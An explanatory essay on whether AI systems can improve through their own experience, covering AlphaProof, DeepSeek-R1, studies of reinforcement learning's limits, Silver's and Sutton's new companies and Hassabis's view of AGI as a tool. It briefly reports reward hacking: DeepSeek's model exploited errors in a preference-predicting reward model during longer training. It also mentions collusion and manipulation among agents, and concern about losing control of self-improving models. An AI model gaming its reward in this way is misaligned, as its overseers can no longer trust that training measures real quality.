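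At each step, the agent observes what it may assume and what it still has to prove. It chooses a tactic, a short command that might simplify an equation or split a claim into cases. The agent loses one point for every tactic, so the shortest proof has the highest return. If a tactic splits the goal in two, only the longer part counts toward the return. For example, if one part needs 3 more tactics and the other needs 7, the agent loses 1 point for the split and 7 for the longer part, for a return of −8. Two parts of 5 tactics each would give −6, so the reward favors dividing problems into parts of similar difficulty.

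AlphaProof learned a great deal from people before it started learning by trial and error. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, about 50 times over. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs.

AlphaProof also needed problems to practise on. A Go program can reach every position it needs by playing from an empty board, but mathematics has no such starting position. The team took about a million problems in ordinary language and used a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate them into some 80 million Lean statements, with several translations of each problem. The translator had started from about 2,500 problems that experts translated by hand. A wrong translation could still be useful, because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them. The translation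 took about 100,000 chip-days of computing, more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof then used for reinforcement learning.

During that stage, AlphaProof searched for proofs much as AlphaZero searches for moves, and the network learned from the successful attempts. But it also kept training on human proofs from Mathlib, which made up 10% of each training batch.

Reinforcement learning still took the agent well beyond its starting point. With only 300 search simulations per problem, the final agent solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not match this even with far more search. The table shows how the final agent's results on unseen problems improved with more computing. The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates, and the Olympiad set leaves out geometry.

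| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 chip-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days of extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days of extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

For the extra training, Gemini wrote simpler, more general or otherwise related versions of each target problem. Further automatic variations brought the total to hundreds of thousands of practice problems per target. AlphaProof practised on these as it had on the original 80 million.

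Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had solved four of the six problems at that year's Olympiad. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three of the problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved, but it needed two to three days of extra training for each. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

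Both of the problems AlphaProof failed to solve were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. On past Olympiad problems, it solved 75.7% in number theory but only 20.3% in combinatorics. In one test, the translator also did worse in combinatorics, translating only 33.3% of the problems correctly, compared with 76.9% in number theory. Poor translations may therefore have left AlphaProof with less useful practice in combinatorics, though the subject may also be harder for it.

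Hubert and colleagues add that competition problems use a fixed set of known concepts, while research mathematicians also have to invent new ones. AlphaProof therefore shows that an agent can go far beyond the proofs it imitated in a subject where people have already defined the concepts and chosen the problems.

### Reasoning without worked examples

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested how much a language model could learn without examples of how to reason. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) built DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model trained to predict text. They skipped the usual next stage, in which a model imitates good answers, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try.

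The model answered each question 16 times. A program gave it one reward for a correct final answer and another, with the same weight, for following the required format. It ignored the quality of the reasoning. Each answer's advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages it, came from comparing its reward with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

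Leaving out the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the reasoning in the correct answers more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore depends on a starting model that sometimes gets the answer right.

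DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches without being rewarded for doing so.

The human data behind this result included the text that trained DeepSeek-V3 Base and the questions with known answers. Based on the training figures, DeepSeek-R1-Zero used about 208,000 questions and produced some 5.3 million answers. Most of the data in this stage came from its own attempts, but it had already learned the necessary language and mathematics from human text.

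DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and the model did poorly at tasks such as writing. To make the more useful DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek went back to training on examples. The last two columns here show how well a model follows instructions and how often a judge prefers its answers to general requests.

| Version | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
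| R1-Zero, no worked examples | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1, thousands of conversational examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2, reinforcement learning for reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3, more examples, including writing | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, final reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement in mathematics, and training on examples helped the model follow instructions. The largest gain on general requests came from the final stage of reinforcement learning, but part of the reward there came from a second model that predicted which answer people would prefer. DeepSeek used this reward for only 400 steps, because longer training led the main model to exploit errors in that model's predictions. Experience was the main source of improvement where DeepSeek could test success reliably, but it was harder to use where the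 reward depended on judgment.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A model could improve in this way without becoming able to solve any new problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem, both before reinforcement learning (the base models) and after it.

They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is

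$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, its average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

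Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion adjustable weights solved about 9% more than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

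A base model can reach the right number through a wrong argument, so the researchers read the reasoning for some of the hardest problems to check whether the model had been guessing. It had solved 25 very hard questions from a school mathematics set, and for 24 of them at least one argument was sound. Coding problems gave further evidence against guessing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

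The researchers also found that the base model was about as likely to produce the trained model's answers as its own more typical ones. This suggests that reinforcement learning had selected lines of reasoning the base model already had, but they checked only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning did solve problems its base model could not.

These results seriously challenge the idea that reinforcement learning on language models works like AlphaZero's self-play. They matter less to someone who wants correct answers, because a base model that is right once in 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the right one. Reinforcement learning may make the other attempts unnecessary.

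Whether an ability was "already in the base model" is also a matter of degree. A model that could solve a problem once in a million attempts would almost certainly fail all of 1,000 attempts. If training raised its success rate to one in two, most people would call that a new ability, even though the base model could have produced the same answer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would find a correct solution given astronomically many attempts, but they argue that the base models they tested succeeded within a practical number.

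### What longer training does

One reply is that the models had not trained for long enough, or on new enough problems. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes researchers who argue that with enough time and novel tasks, reinforcement learning can find solutions the base model could not. Experiments on artificial tasks offer some support. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports that several found large improvements in pass@k, particularly when a task required combining simpler skills.

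But longer training on the same problems can lower a model's score when it gets many attempts at each problem. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on a set of mathematics problems and tested it on two harder sets. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, its average score with one attempt barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%. With 256 attempts, its score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

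Chen and colleagues attribute this to training on problems the model could already solve. The model attempted each problem eight times during training. If it succeeded once, its success rate might be about 1 in 8, and 256 attempts at that rate would almost certainly include a success. Further training on that problem could make success more frequent but could hardly improve pass@256. It also concentrated the model's attempts on the kinds of solution it already produced most often, which could make other problems harder to solve.

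The calculation slightly overstates the point, because one success in eight attempts doesn't establish a success rate of 1 in 8. A model with a 1% success rate has about a 7.7% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts is about 92%, which training could still improve a little.

Their other results are better evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities. After training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. These gains did not show in the overall score because the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This suggests that what a model practises on matters at least as much as how long it trains.

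*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that showed little or no activity early in reinforcement learning but were active by the end. It concludes that reinforcement learning built new reasoning behaviour as well as strengthening existing behaviour. The finding suggests this but doesn't prove that the trained model can solve problems its base model could not, since the base model might have reached the same answers in another way.

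The starting model still limits what reinforcement learning can do. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already produces good answers often enough. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to learn some examples even when they receive a positive reward for them.

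So reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base does in practice, but it doesn't do so reliably. Gains seem most likely on problems just beyond the model's present ability, which is also the survey's summary of the consensus. AlphaProof's scheduler similarly favoured problems that the agent solved only some of the time, and lowered the priority of those the agent had mastered or consistently failed.

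### Agents that start with demonstrations

Many websites and other digital tools don't provide a clear reward, as mathematics does. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* tested whether agents could learn from their own actions without one. The researchers started with expert demonstrations. In each demonstrated situation, the agent tried several other actions and recorded what happened.

The agent could learn from these records in two ways. It could train to predict the results of its actions, which gave it a simple world model. It could also compare its results with the expert's, write an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and train on that explanation. Neither method required a reward, but the second used the expert as a standard.

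Both methods beat pure imitation in all eight environments, with three language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In a travel-planning test, the largest model's success rate rose from 17.2% with imitation to 32.2% with self-written explanations. Web navigation remained difficult, and the same model improved only from 4.9% to 8.5%.

The simulated shop WebShop supplies a reward, so the researchers could also add reinforcement learning there. The largest model had a success rate of zero before training.

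| Training before reinforcement learning | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Imitation and predicting results | 58.6% | 91.4% |

Reinforcement learning added about 33 percentage points in both cases. In the second, early experience had already added 11, so the agent's own experience contributed nearly as much as imitation. But the two contributions were not independent. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model in three environments, it did worst in all of them and training was unstable. An agent that never completes a purchase learns little from a reward given at the end, and DQN had the same problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

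With early experience, agents needed only an eighth of the demonstrations in WebShop, and half in a household simulation, to beat agents trained by imitation on the full set. This is good evidence that experience can replace some human data, though all these agents still started with an expert's examples.

SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for three-dimensional video games, starts with even more human data. It is built on Gemini and learned how to act from recordings of people playing. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent can follow instructions in games it never trained on and comes much closer to human performance than its predecessor. The team includes Legg and Volodymyr Mnih, the first author of the original DQN paper, so people who helped develop learning from scratch have also worked on agents that begin with human data.

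SIMA 2 can also improve in a new game without further human demonstrations. Gemini proposes tasks and scores the attempts, and the agent learns from the results, even on tasks the game itself doesn't score. But Gemini learned what success looks like from human data, so the agent's reward still depends on that data. The reward is also less reliable than an Atari score, because Gemini can misjudge what happened on the screen.

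### A learning rule without a human designer

The best recent example of learning without human data again comes from games. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually use learning rules designed by people, such as the Q-learning formula. *disco rl* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a *Nature* paper, presents a system that discovers such a rule for itself. Silver and Singh, who co-wrote "Reward is enough", were on the team.

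In this system, many agents play games and learn from their experience, while a second network determines how each agent updates its policy and predictions. Training adjusts the second network so that the agents earn more reward. Agents using the resulting rule predicted quantities that the designers had not chosen, including some that helped to identify large upcoming rewards.

One version, Disco57, learned its rule from 57 Atari games and scored 13.86 on them, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score averages the middle half of the results on a scale where a human tester gets 1, and it was higher than that of any earlier rule designed by people. The rule's success in unfamiliar environments, such as the complicated dungeon game NetHack, is more informative because it was not learned from them. A version that learned from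 a wider range of environments did better still.

The agents learned without data from human play, but people supplied the games, the scores, the networks and the procedure for improving the rule. The result fits Sutton's bitter lesson more closely than AlphaProof does, because computation replaced something researchers had previously designed by hand. But it doesn't show that an agent could learn to write a letter or understand a request without human text, since the experiments used simulated environments with rewards already in place.

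For general-purpose models, it is much harder to say whether experience is now the main source of improvement, because companies rarely publish how much of a new model's progress comes from each stage of training. In January 2026, Hassabis told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that Google DeepMind was still seeing gains both from the initial training on large data sets and from later stages, and that there was "plenty of headroom" in techniques they already knew (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). Hassabis had access to the results, but he gave a judgment, not a measurement. His account suggests that learning from human data was still improving the models.

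### Games without instructions

One objection to models built on human data is that they will fail in situations unlike anything in their training. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this with small games that come without instructions. A player must work out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. The score depends on both the share of games a system completes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

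People can solve all the games. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that the best of the leading models scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March. The top score had reached 30% by July, and in September the foundation gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. For that score, Astra used the standard harness, the same software for every developer's model, which shows the model the game and carries out its actions.

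GPT-6 Astra comes from a line of models that first learn from human text, and it can now work out many unfamiliar games. This is some evidence against the view that starting from human data leads to a dead end. MuZero's best Atari results took more than ten years' worth of play on each game. A model that has already learned what keys, doors and obstacles usually do has far less to learn from play.

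But the result also supports Silver and Sutton. The model couldn't have learned the rules of an unseen game from text, so it had to try actions and observe the consequences. Silver and Sutton count this kind of adjustment during a task as learning from experience, even if the network's weights stay fixed. Reinforcement learning during training may also have made the model better at exploring, but the score can't separate that effect from what the model learned from text. The score also doesn't show how the model would do outside games, because the puzzles have fixed rules and a wrong move wastes only a few actions.

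The foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context (the information available to it while it works). With this harness, the model scored 99.9%. The difference between the two scores suggests that much of the model's difficulty was in keeping track of what it had already found out. Both results date from the same day, so the difference doesn't show improvement over time, and the specially adapted harness makes the higher score less comparable with other models' scores.

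### Learning that lasts

A model with fixed weights can use what it finds out during a game while it has a record of that game, but once the record is gone, it has to work out the rules again. An agent with the lifelong stream of experience that Silver and Sutton describe would need to retain what it learned and use it in later tasks, which researchers call continual learning.

Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that the problem "has not been cracked yet". Google had just released Personal Intelligence, which uses a person's data to tailor Google's assistant, and he described it as the first baby steps. He wanted the model itself to change over time, instead of only having the user's data in its context. He suggested combining foundation models with methods from AlphaZero and related systems, which had kept building on what they had learned, but he said it remained to be seen whether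 those methods would work outside games.

AlphaProof's extra training achieves part of this, since it changes the network after the main training has finished and helps it solve a problem it could not solve before. But the training specializes the network for one chosen problem through two to three days of practice on related ones. An assistant would have to learn from many unrelated tasks in the order they came up, often without a program to check its answers.

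A model that kept learning would also have to retain its earlier abilities. Chen and colleagues' model became unable to solve some problems it had solved earlier, even though it was still training on the same set, and new kinds of task would make such losses harder to avoid. Updating the weights of each user's assistant would also cost more, because the company would have to store and test a different model for each user instead of improving one shared model and checking it before release.

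The ARC-AGI-3 results from September 2026 show clear progress on memory within a task since Hassabis's remark, but they don't test whether a model does better on its next task because of what it learned in the last one. As of early October 2026, no public result appears to show a general-purpose model that keeps learning from everyday use for months and retains its existing abilities.

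## Does Google DeepMind still hold this vision?

Google DeepMind as a whole probably never held this vision in the form Silver and Sutton gave it in 2025. Its current programme starts from foundation models, which are large models first trained on broad and mostly human-made data, and improves them with reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton have each founded a company to pursue learning from experience.

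### Silver's company

Silver left Google DeepMind around the turn of 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, Kahn (2026) examined British company records and found that a friend of Silver's set up the firm in November 2025. Silver became a director in January 2026, after officially leaving Google DeepMind. In April, investors put in $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. Kahn calls this the largest seed investment (first round of funding) ever made in Europe.

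Google DeepMind also wants to build superintelligence, so its disagreement with Silver was probably over how to do it, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* suggests. Silver considers large language models fundamentally limited because they are based on human knowledge. He wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". That sounds more radical than the 2025 chapter, in which human data still had a role.

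Four of the six cofounders who joined him by September 2026 had worked with him at Google DeepMind. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable. He was first author of the work on a learning rule that a computer discovered. Oh and two of the others also worked on AlphaStar, so they know from experience how much a *StarCraft* agent gained from human replays.

*AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ineffable had no product when it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing in June. The funding shows that investors have confidence in Silver, but it isn't evidence that his method works. The cloud contract doesn't show that Google shares his view either, since a cloud business can profit from customers whose research plans it would not adopt.

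### Sutton and Oak Lab

It is unclear whether Sutton still worked at Google DeepMind when the chapter appeared in April 2025. Journalists described him as head of its Alberta laboratory, but this may have been out of date. He has since founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student of his at the University of Alberta.

The two explained their plans in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton called it "a big mistake" to hope, as many developers do, that synthetic (program-generated) data will make up for the limited supply of human text. He based this on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, the claim that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, in large part because it contains so many other agents. He argued that a simulator can cover only a tiny part of such a world, and he wants agents that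 never stop learning for the same reason.

Javed added that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good. He gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Experts would have to work out what data it needed before training it on synthetic data, but a drone that learned from its own flights would not need the experts.

Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that developers can measure whether a data set improves a model, and pointed out that some newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever they didn't match real driving. He does want agents to practise in simulators, but ones that the agents have learned themselves and can correct when a prediction fails. Such a simulator is the world model described in the 2025 chapter.

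Javed's argument is persuasive for drones and cars, but much less so for mathematics. AlphaProof practised on problem statements written by a language model, and proof-checking software judged its attempts. The statements were synthetic data and the attempts to prove them were experience, so a developer can use synthetic data to produce experience.

Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example of his bitter lesson, because they scale well with computation but depend on a finite supply of text. He dismissed the idea that such a model learns while people use it, because its weights don't change during use. He and Silver had taken a broader view of learning in their 2025 chapter, which counted adapting to information in the model's context.

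Sutton does not object to prior knowledge in principle, as he had told Patel. He expects that in future people will copy an experienced agent and let the copy continue from there, instead of training each new agent on data from the internet. The copy would start with plenty of knowledge that the earlier agent had acquired.

Oak Lab wants to build a mind with a trillion adjustable weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. One obstacle is that networks tend to lose old abilities when they learn new ones. According to Sequoia Capital's summary, the founders think this is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from Sutton's group. The algorithm regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units, which helps the network stay able to learn. Retaining what it has already learned is a different problem, so the founders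 still need to demonstrate their claim on a large, general-purpose system.

### Hassabis on foundation models

Hassabis gave a very different account in January 2026, the month Silver joined Ineffable's board. He told Kantrowitz he was sure that large foundation models would be "the key component" of the final AGI systems. He was unsure only whether they would be the whole system or one part of it. He rejected the view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, that such models are a dead end.

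Hassabis thought AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, which might be in continual learning, memory, more efficient use of context, or long-term reasoning and planning. He said Google DeepMind could pursue both the scaling of current methods and entirely new ideas "with maximum force". He counts much innovation as part of scaling, so the two overlap, and he gave no figures for how the company divides its staff or computing between them.

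Much of Hassabis's list overlaps with what Silver and Sutton want, including agents that keep learning and plan far ahead. Hassabis even called learning synonymous with intelligence. But he wants to add these abilities to a model that already contains much human knowledge, while Silver sees starting from such a model as a limit.

Hassabis's standard for AGI gives some support to Silver's argument, because imitating existing work will not be enough to meet it. The standard requires a system that could come up with a theory like general relativity or invent a new genre of art, and he thought current systems were nowhere near that. Hassabis suggested that hybrid systems might help, and mentioned AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to programs and an evolutionary procedure keeps the ones that score well. AlphaEvolve is a fair illustration of his approach because it searches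 for a high score while still using human data.

### Reinforcement learning on top of a foundation model

In Hassabis's programme, developers first pre-train a foundation model on large amounts of data. They then use reinforcement learning in post-training to make the model's answers more useful and to improve the intermediate steps it works through before answering.

A language model trained with reinforcement learning has all the basic parts of a reward-maximizing agent. The text so far is the observation, the next token is the action, the model is the policy, and a checking program or a second model supplies the reward. The change is that the policy has already learned a lot before it receives its first reward.

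In a common version of this training, developers also penalize the model for moving too far from where it started. Write π₀ for the model before reinforcement learning, π for the model after it, and r(y) for the reward of an answer y. The training then looks for the π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first part is the average reward. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the size of the penalty. In the ideal solution, the probability of each answer is proportional to

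$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a question has one correct answer, which gets a reward of 1, while all others get 0, and β is 0.2. Training multiplies the weight of the correct answer by e⁵, or about 148. If the original model gave that answer 1% of the time, the ideal trained model gives it 60% of the time. If the original model gave it once in a million attempts, the ideal trained model still gives it only about 0.015% of the time. A smaller penalty would allow a larger increase, and some developers drop the penalty. But training uses answers the model produces, and it would hardly ever produce this one.

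AlphaZero started from random play, so it had no earlier policy to stay close to. Google doesn't publish all the details of how it trains Gemini, so the formula describes the general method, which may differ from what Google does.

This is consistent with the 2021 hypothesis, under which an agent could learn from other people and from prediction, but it departs from Silver and Sutton's 2025 forecast that experience would become the main source of improvement. If Google DeepMind devoted most of its training effort to reinforcement learning, its remaining disagreement with Silver would mostly be about the starting point.

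### The August 2026 change

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and Gemini's development, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, describes the change as formalizing Hassabis's move from daily management to AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI.

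Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory, was the second author of the 2013 paper that introduced DQN, DeepMind's first success with reward-maximizing agents. But his main product is a foundation model. When he took over, the next flagship version of Gemini was months late.

Several well-known researchers left in the same period. Oriol Vinyals, AlphaStar's first author, joined Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean in a new company that aims to automate research. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Some of those who left had worked on language models and others on the older game-playing programs, so Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have been pushing out people who favoured reinforcement learning.

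Kavukcuoglu's own views on agents are harder to establish. The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind* lists the arrival of autonomous systems among its subjects. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) summarizes a later interview with the Financial Times, in which Kavukcuoglu said that AGI was still the laboratory's guiding ambition. He also said that AI models increasingly help to develop their successors, and that this had led to the recent leap in Google's models. He added that Google would keep people overseeing the process because of concerns about losing control.

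This kind of self-improvement is learning from experience in Silver and Sutton's sense if the model also learns from the results of its experiments. But a model may write better training code for its successor and learn nothing itself from whether the code worked. Kavukcuoglu does not appear to have said publicly whether he expects agents to learn mainly from experience in this sense.

### Four routes beyond AGI

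Two essays from autumn 2026 give some idea of what people at Google now expect. Both appeared on the website of the DeepMind Institute, which Google and Google DeepMind launched on September 16. Curi describes the institute as a forum for researchers inside and outside the company in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (2026). Legg, Hassabis and Manyika lead it, according to Infobae's *Google lanza el Instituto DeepMind para debatir sobre el futuro* (2026). According to the institute's website, its pieces reflect their authors' ideas and "should not be read as Google's official view".

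Genewein (2026), a research scientist at Google DeepMind, considers how AI might get from AGI to superintelligence in *What comes after AGI?*. He defines superintelligence as a system that consistently outperforms large groups of experts, even on work that takes people years. He describes four routes. Two news summaries cover these routes and their likely obstacles: *Что будет после AGI* (2026), in Russian, and Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, in Romanian.

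| Route | What would improve | Possible obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Size of models, amount of data, computing per request | Scarce good data, diminishing returns, limited infrastructure |
| New paradigms | Continual learning, world models, decisions, invention of concepts | No agreement on whether present designs can be extended or need replacing |
| Coordination | Teamwork among very many agents | Cost of coordinating, spread of errors, manipulation, collusion |
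| Recursive self-improvement | Code, model designs, training methods, chips, data | Unreliable evaluation |

Genewein places AlphaZero under recursive self-improvement, as a system that became superhuman by learning from its own play, and places continual learning and world models under new paradigms. Silver and Sutton present these as one programme, but Genewein divides them between two routes and allows that the other routes may matter as much. AlphaZero could use the rules of the game to determine who had won. The obstacle to self-improvement is that a system that improves its own training needs an equally reliable way to tell whether a change has helped.

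Genewein thinks that running AGI faster and in greater numbers might be enough to produce some forms of superintelligence. Over the past decade, computing power per dollar grew about 1.5 times a year, and training algorithms became 3 to 6 times more efficient each year. Together, these rates make a given result 4.5 to 9 times cheaper every year. He suggests that an intellectual task needing $1 billion of computing today might need only $1,000 in ten years. This millionfold fall requires about a fourfold improvement each year, so his estimate is slightly conservative if the trends continue.

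Whether they will continue for ten years is very uncertain. Cheaper computing would also help an agent that learns in a simulator much more than a health assistant that waits weeks for each result.

### Societies of agents

In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) focus on coordination, which they expect to matter both before and after AGI. They argue that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. They compare this with the history of life, in which major transitions such as the evolution of multicellular organisms were highly social.

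In *Agent networks*, the business adviser Neely (2026) quotes some details of Bratton and colleagues' argument. They observe that the best current agents already divide work among several models. Such an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", because it is a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. They attribute much of the collective intelligence to the rules and feedback that connect the parts, and claim that a good arrangement can often outperform a nominally smarter single model.

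GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own tools, which gives this last claim some indirect support, but that test involved one model with better software around it, not a society of agents. Coordination also gets harder as a group grows. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might need to exchange information, and a hundred form 4,950.

"Reward is enough" treats other agents as part of one agent's environment, so each member of a society of agents could still maximize its own reward. But the society as a whole need not have a reward or a policy, any more than a city does, so it is not simply a larger version of the agent in that paper. AlphaStar's league trained many agents against one another to produce one strong player, whereas Bratton and colleagues are interested in what the group itself can do.

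Some Google DeepMind researchers take a similar possibility seriously. *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a safety proposal by five of them, including Nenad Tomašev and Simon Osindero, for what they call "Patchwork AGI". They think general intelligence could emerge from a network of specialized agents, partly because using a specialist for each task may cost less than running one universal model. They accept that there is no convincing evidence of such a system yet, and that AGI may still arrive as a single model.

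## What do Google DeepMind's leaders mean when they call AGI a tool?

When Hassabis looked for investors in 2010, DeepMind's two-step business plan was to solve intelligence, by which he meant building AGI, and then use it to solve everything else. He recalled the plan in a May 2026 conversation at Stanford University, which McDowell (2026) published for the university's business school. The second step treats AGI as a means to something else, and Hassabis still talks about it that way, often calling it a tool.

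Most tools do nothing until someone uses them. An agent that pursues reward for months seems quite different, so it matters what Hassabis means by "tool."

### The ultimate tool for science

In October 2024, just after learning that he had won the Nobel Prize in chemistry, Hassabis said in a phone interview for the prize's website that AI built in the right way "could be the ultimate tool to help scientists" (*Demis Hassabis*, 2024). He said such systems are good at finding patterns in data but can't work out the right question or hypothesis, so a person has to provide it. He expected this to hold for "the next foreseeable future".

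AlphaFold, the program behind the prize, fits this description well. A biologist gives it a protein's sequence of building blocks, and within seconds it predicts the shape the protein folds into and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. The biologist chooses the protein and decides what to do with the answer.

A month later, Hassabis and Manyika (2024) wrote in Fortune that AI could be "the ultimate tool to help accelerate scientific discovery". They presented DeepMind's mission of building AGI as part of their work towards this goal, so they were thinking of AGI as well as specialized programs such as AlphaFold.

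Near the end of their conversation, published in the journal *Daedalus* in early 2026, Manyika asked Hassabis whether scientists should think of AI as a tool, a collaborator or something altogether different. Hassabis answered that it would be an amazing tool "for the next decade or so". Human experts would supply the hypotheses, and AI might make those experts ten or a hundred times more efficient. He thought it was hard to be certain about what would come after that, but perhaps the systems would "become more like collaborators".

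Hassabis has also used the word "tool" to reject religious language about AI. An interviewer asked him about people in the industry who talk of "building God". He replied that such language didn't suit him and that he thought of AI as a scientific tool like a telescope or a microscope, according to *Demis Hassabis parle de « Probabilité non nulle de désastre »*, an article on the French website Developpez. He added that people have always made better and better instruments to investigate reality. The article gives his reply in French and identifies the interview only as one on YouTube, so his English wording may differ slightly.

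### Four meanings of "tool"

Hassabis's comparison of AGI to a telescope doesn't show which similarities he has in mind. A telescope serves human purposes, has no goals of its own and stays under its owner's control. It also isn't a moral patient (a being whose interests matter for their own sake), and nobody expects it to be humanity's successor.

In other cases, only some of these senses of "tool" apply. A guide dog serves its owner and usually obeys, but it has goals of its own, and most people think it is wrong to hurt it. A computer worm has no interests that anybody needs to respect, but its author may be unable to stop it once it has spread. An AI system could also be a tool in some of these senses and not in others.

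| Statement by Hassabis | Serves human purposes | Has no goals of its own | Stays under human control | Is neither a moral patient nor a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize interview, 2024 | Yes | Partly: people supply the questions | Implied | Left open |
| Reply about "building God" | Yes | Implied by the comparison | Implied by the comparison | Rejects a god, leaves the rest open |
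| Hassabis and Manyika, 2026 | Yes | Partly, for about a decade | Left open | Left open |
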